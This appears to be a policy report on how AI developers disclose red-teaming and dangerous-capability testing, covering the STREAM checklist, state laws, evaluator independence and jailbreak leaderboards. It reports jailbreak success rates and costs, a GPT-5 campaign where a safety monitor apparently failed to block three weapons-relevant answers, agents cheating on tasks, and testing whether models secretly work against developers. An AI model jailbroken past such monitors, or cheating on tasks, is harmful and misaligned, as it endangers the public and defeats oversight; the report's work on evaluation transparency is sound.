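| California SB 53 | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Not required, but developers state how far they were involved | Yes, with redactions | 1 January 2026 |
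| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California | Yes, with redactions | 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This rule is useful because readers at least learn that something is missing. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An accurate volume figure might conceivably break that rule if it suggested far more testing of such a risk than took place, though a court would have to decide.

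### STREAM, a checklist for benchmark results

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist of 28 questions about how a system card reports its tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Some questions are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

The checklist covers benchmarks on chemical and biological dangers but leaves out red-teaming, which McCaslin and colleagues consider a different method with many of the same reporting problems. Most of the questions have close counterparts in red-teaming, which the last column of the table suggests.

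| Group of questions | What a developer reports about a benchmark | Counterpart for a red-teaming campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger in question, results that would rule it in or out, an example question | The harm testers looked for, and which findings would have changed the release decision |
| Construction and grading | Number and type of questions, grading method, agreement between graders | Instructions, number of attempts, who validated the reports |
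| Elicitation | Exact model version, active safeguards, methods used to get the model's best performance | Version, safeguard stack, testers' access and tools |
| Performance | Average or best score, uncertainty, number of runs | Reports, failure types and severity |
| Baseline | Scores of human experts or another comparison | The same testers' results on an older model |
| Interpretation | Conclusions, time to study the results before release, disagreements | The same, plus repairs and open findings |

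STREAM's question about disagreements would have been useful for GPT-5, because FAR.AI's account of its findings sounded more serious than the one in OpenAI's card. A developer following STREAM would have had to mention any notable difference of interpretation.

STREAM does not cover hours, headcounts or repairs, because they are hardly needed for a benchmark. Audit Cards, another proposal from 2025 that McCaslin and colleagues mention, comes closer to covering volume figures. Under it, evaluators would report the context of their work, including limits on their computing and data access, and whether anyone independent reviewed it.

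STREAM also grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for accurately describing a weak test. That description would let readers see that the test was weak, which makes this less of a flaw.

Other guidance covers different parts of the problem. Majumdar and colleagues point to a long-standing catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency, which includes red-team exercises that imitate attacks on an organisation's systems. The catalogue covers how organisations protect themselves, not what they tell the public. The Frontier Model Forum's draft framework would help developers grade individual jailbreaks, but a list of grades doesn't show how much effort went into finding them.

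### How three system cards scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had worked on STREAM. For most benchmarks, two of them scored the card separately, then all three settled disagreements, occasionally by vote. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

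| System card | Benchmark | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented benchmark | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented benchmarks | 5 of 19 |

For eight of the 23 criteria, at least one card gave all of the information, and for another eight, at least one card gave part of it but none gave all. Developers could therefore improve their cards a great deal by copying each other. No card met the other seven criteria. For example, none included a sample question or specified which results would have led to a different conclusion about the model's abilities.

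Missing details can change the meaning of a score. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. Both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI identified the version it had used in the o3 card, but didn't mention that this version might hide an improvement.

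Google's card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model outscored them on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took the harder version of the virology test. Still, without the expert scores, readers of Google's card would have seen only a modest improvement over the last model.

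Developers can often close such gaps easily. By August 2025, OpenAI had switched to the harder virology test for GPT-5 on SecureBio's recommendation, and it reported the median expert score of 22.1%.

The three cards all date from spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were unusually detailed. Other developers' cards at the time were probably worse. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that reporting was improving, so the scores are not a reliable measure of current cards. They left out red-teaming because STREAM also leaves it out.

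One item on the checklist, the exact version tested, matters just as much for red-teaming. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that some developers say they ran their final safety tests on the version they released, while others don't mention it.

### Who vouches for the evaluators?

STREAM lets a developer keep sensitive details out of its card if it gives them to an independent third party and publishes that party's statement. Reed and colleagues accepted such statements in their scoring. This works only if readers have reason to trust the third party.

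The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, has a standard called AEF-1. The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, explains that AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy on conflicts of interest. Transluce also discloses there that 6% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy.

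Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 is far too weak. He says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In his view, AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't clearly forbid a competitor from controlling them. In his invented example, a man founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, leaves, and sets up an organisation that evaluates the company. During the evaluation, she offers him a job at four times his salary.

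The example is deliberately extreme, but one of Bak-Coleman's points applies to nearly every evaluator. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator back. Disclosure rules can't remove that pressure while developers choose who gets access, but they still help readers. Someone who knows that 38% of Transluce's revenue came from employees of two developers can decide how much weight to give its findings on those developers.

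Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Anthropic wants the team to examine evidence that the company can't publish and to report reasoned conclusions.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November 2026: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

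Apollo's publication terms are better than those in OpenAI's pilot review that summer, when reviewers couldn't independently disclose what the company had removed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything it learns only from talking to employees. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal.

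Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from specific safety claims by the developer and try to verify or disprove them, which is a different starting point from most red-teaming. Apollo will examine four claims at OpenAI, including the claim that strong evaluations and red-teaming don't get the models to work secretly against their developers. Six people working full time for four months would put in roughly 3,800 hours, and readers will know which claims those hours were spent testing.

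### Publishing common tests instead of effort

Outsiders can also avoid having to compare red-teaming effort by giving every model the same test. Gray Swan does this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, using 17 benchmarks it writes itself, and has published reports on 78 models. It tests new models as they come out and says it publishes every result. When the tracker launched, Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models, which anyone can download, did worst.

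The table shows results for three models released in November 2026. The first two columns give the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, and the third gives the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on an ordinary task.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

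This table shows which of these models is easier to jailbreak better than any count of red-teaming hours in the developers' cards. But the percentages for chemical and biological misuse cover only a single attempt. Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data, which makes the tests harder for outsiders to check.

In the tracker, Gray Swan reports 8.5 million conversations from 19 public red-teaming competitions since September 2024. For the newest competition, which ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, it lists 4,508 participants, 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 successes. An attempt here is a single message, so the 5.7 million attempts and the 8.5 million conversations measure different things.

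Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded at least once, and they averaged about 133 successes each. Gray Swan gives more detail than most developers, but it does not report how many types of failure were found.

Gray Swan has ties to the companies it ranks. OpenAI describes it as an external testing partner, and Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A December entry in the tracker's changelog adds a credit to Meta, another AI developer, on the benchmark for cheating, with no explanation of whether Meta contributed money, data or something else. None of this shows the results are wrong, but the tracker's independence matters more than usual because outsiders can't rerun its private tests.

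FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead reports how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts. A price is easier to interpret than a number of hours or GPU-hours, and it could in principle combine the two. FAR.AI launched the leaderboard with a proposed minimum standard for safeguards, which consists entirely of defences that some developers already use.

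However, common tests can't replace reports on a developer's own red-teaming. They compare models on attacks devised in advance, and don't show how hard the developer looked for weaknesses specific to its own product or whether it fixed what it found.

### A one-page record for a campaign

A developer could report each campaign on one page with twelve fields. Most of the fields correspond to questions in STREAM, but hours, failure types and repairs are additions. The last column applies these fields to the GPT-5 campaign in which 19 biology specialists looked for jailbreaks through the API.

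| Field | What the developer would state | GPT-5 campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Target and version | Exact model, tools and active safeguards | **Partly given.** gpt-5-thinking with web browsing, a code environment and a prototype monitor; exact version missing |
| Access | The interface, and anything testers could see or do that users can't | **Partly given.** API; no word on feedback from the monitor or on account bans |
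| Testers and selection | Number, expertise and reasons for choosing them | **Given.** 19 people with PhDs in biological fields, half chosen for computational biology and half with substantial red-teaming experience |
| Instructions | The task, its limits, examples and rewards | **Partly given.** Find jailbreaks and judge what an attacker could learn in a short time |
| Hours | Total hours and length of the campaign | **Given.** About 380 hours over 10 days |
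| Attempts | Number, and what counts as one | **Blank** |
| Valid reports | Number submitted and number confirmed | **Partly given.** 46 submitted; "most" contained some forbidden content |
| Failure types | Number, number seen only once, and the rule for grouping | **Blank** |
| Severity | Number of findings at each grade, and the scale | **Partly given.** 3 of practical use for weapons; no grades for the other 43 |
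| Time to first serious failure | Hours of work before it | **Blank** |
| Fixes | Number repaired, number still open, and who verified the repairs | **Blank** |
| Withheld | Kind of material, reason, and who outside the company has seen it | **Partly given.** An internal report has more detail, some of it potentially useful to attackers |

OpenAI's card provides complete information for two fields, partial information for six, and none for four. This campaign is one of the best documented in the card, so the records for most of the others would be less complete.

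OpenAI could probably fill in each blank field with one line. Readers can't tell whether all three serious answers came from one technique, which a single repair might have fixed, or from three, which would mean a broader weakness. OpenAI says its existing monitor would have blocked the three answers, but it doesn't say whether it also repaired the model.

It would also be useful to report the time to the first serious failure. If the three serious findings had turned up at random at a steady rate, the first would have taken about 95 hours on average, with only about a 4% chance of it appearing within five hours. A first finding after five hours would therefore suggest that one weakness was much easier to find than the average of 127 hours per finding implies.

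A partly completed field can still leave out something important. OpenAI says that a prototype of the monitoring system was switched on in all its biology campaigns, but also that the monitor "would have" blocked the three serious answers, which suggests that it didn't block them at the time. Perhaps the prototype only recorded answers, in which case the testers were in effect attacking the model without one of its main protections. Or perhaps the final version was stronger, in which case the testers had got past a weaker version.

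### Would the record help attackers?

Most of the fields would be of little use to an attacker. Knowing that 19 biologists worked for 380 hours doesn't help anyone break a model. The number of unrepaired failures and the time to the first serious failure are more sensitive, because attackers could learn from the first that there is something to find and from a short time that finding it may not take long. Detailed instructions could also reveal which dangers worry a developer most.

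Developers already publish some of this, as OpenAI did with UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5. If even a number seems too risky to publish, the developer could put it in a confidential annex for a government institute or an embedded evaluator, along with the transcripts and the full instructions. The developer would publicly disclose that the annex exists, what kind of information it contains and who has read it. SB 53 already requires something similar for redactions.

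A developer could also delay publishing the number of open severe failures until it had repaired them or until 90 days after release, whichever came first. Without the deadline, a developer that never repaired the failures might never publish the number. Even at the deadline, the developer would have to publish only the number, not the method.

An outside reader of the annex should also separate what it checked from what it took on trust. METR did this in its work on GPT-5 by listing the assumptions behind its conclusions and the statements from OpenAI that supported them. One such statement was that training hadn't directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR had three weeks and couldn't test every statement itself. Its list was more informative than a plain endorsement would have been.

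### What it would cost

Developers already have much of the information. They know whom they hired, for how long and with what instructions, and their systems usually log the attempts. McCaslin and colleagues point out that companies write system cards under severe time pressure, and argue that a standard makes the writing easier because nobody has to decide each time what to include. They provide a three-page template for STREAM.

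Sorting reports into failure types and grading them takes more work. At half an hour per report, the 46 from the biology campaign would take 23 hours, or about 6% of the time the testers spent. That time would be well spent, because it would show whether they found 3 weaknesses or 30. The 157,308 successes in Gray Swan's November figures would take more than 2,600 hours even at one minute each. An organiser working at that scale would have to use software to group them and have people check a sample, and should disclose this in the record.

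Independent verification costs the most, and smaller developers may struggle to pay for it. Requiring it only for severe findings would be reasonable. In the GPT-5 campaign, that would have meant retesting three jailbreaks.

### Gaming the record

Any published measure gives developers a reason to improve the number instead of the product. Suppose the developer had added 3,420 hours of work by people with no chance of finding anything to the GPT-5 campaign. The total would be 3,800 hours, still with three serious findings, and the average per finding would rise from 127 hours to 1,267. The model would look ten times safer and the testing ten times more thorough.

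The other fields make this trick easier to spot, because readers would notice that most of the testers had no relevant expertise. A developer could still use subtler tricks, such as merging 12 failure types into 4 broad ones, defining "serious" so narrowly that nothing qualifies, or giving testers instructions that lead them away from known weaknesses.

Setting the definitions before the campaign starts would help with all three. STREAM similarly requires developers to say which results would have changed their conclusions and whether they registered this in advance. Reed and colleagues found no card that stated such conditions concretely. They accept that developers may prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole, so they suggest publishing indicative results rather than binding thresholds. Before a campaign, a developer might write that two practically useful answers within 400 hours would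 count as a serious weakness in the model's own refusals, and by that standard the GPT-5 campaign found such a weakness.

Selective reporting is harder to prevent, because readers can't tell from the record of one campaign whether the developer left out others. A company could run five campaigns and publish accurate records of only the two with the best results. McCaslin and colleagues give an example from medicine, where Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing the drug. A remedy used for clinical trials would also suit red-teaming. The developer would register every campaign with an outside body before it began, and list them all in the system card, including any it stopped early. An embedded evaluator with access to internal schedules and invoices could check the list.

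### False comparisons

A common format may also make different campaigns look more alike than they are. Two developers could each report 19 testers, 380 hours and three serious findings, even if one tested a bare model for biological dangers and the other tested a finished product for fraud. Journalists and customers might still rank them. Without a standard format, readers can easily see that figures such as 5,000 hours and 700,000 GPU-hours aren't comparable.

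This is a good reason not to combine the fields into a single score, but they are still worth reporting, because the first four (target, access, testers and instructions) show readers that two campaigns differ. Shared tests such as Gray Swan's and FAR.AI's are a better basis for ranking models, while a campaign record is more useful for checking a developer's claims about its own testing.

Apollo's approach suggests that developers could make that purpose clear by putting the claim at the top of the page. For the testing by the 19 biologists, the claim might be that an attacker with API access couldn't quickly get practical help with biological weapons. The model's refusals didn't support that claim, since the biologists got such help three times. The claim therefore depended on the monitor, so the record would need to show that someone had tried those three jailbreaks against the version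 of the monitor that OpenAI released.
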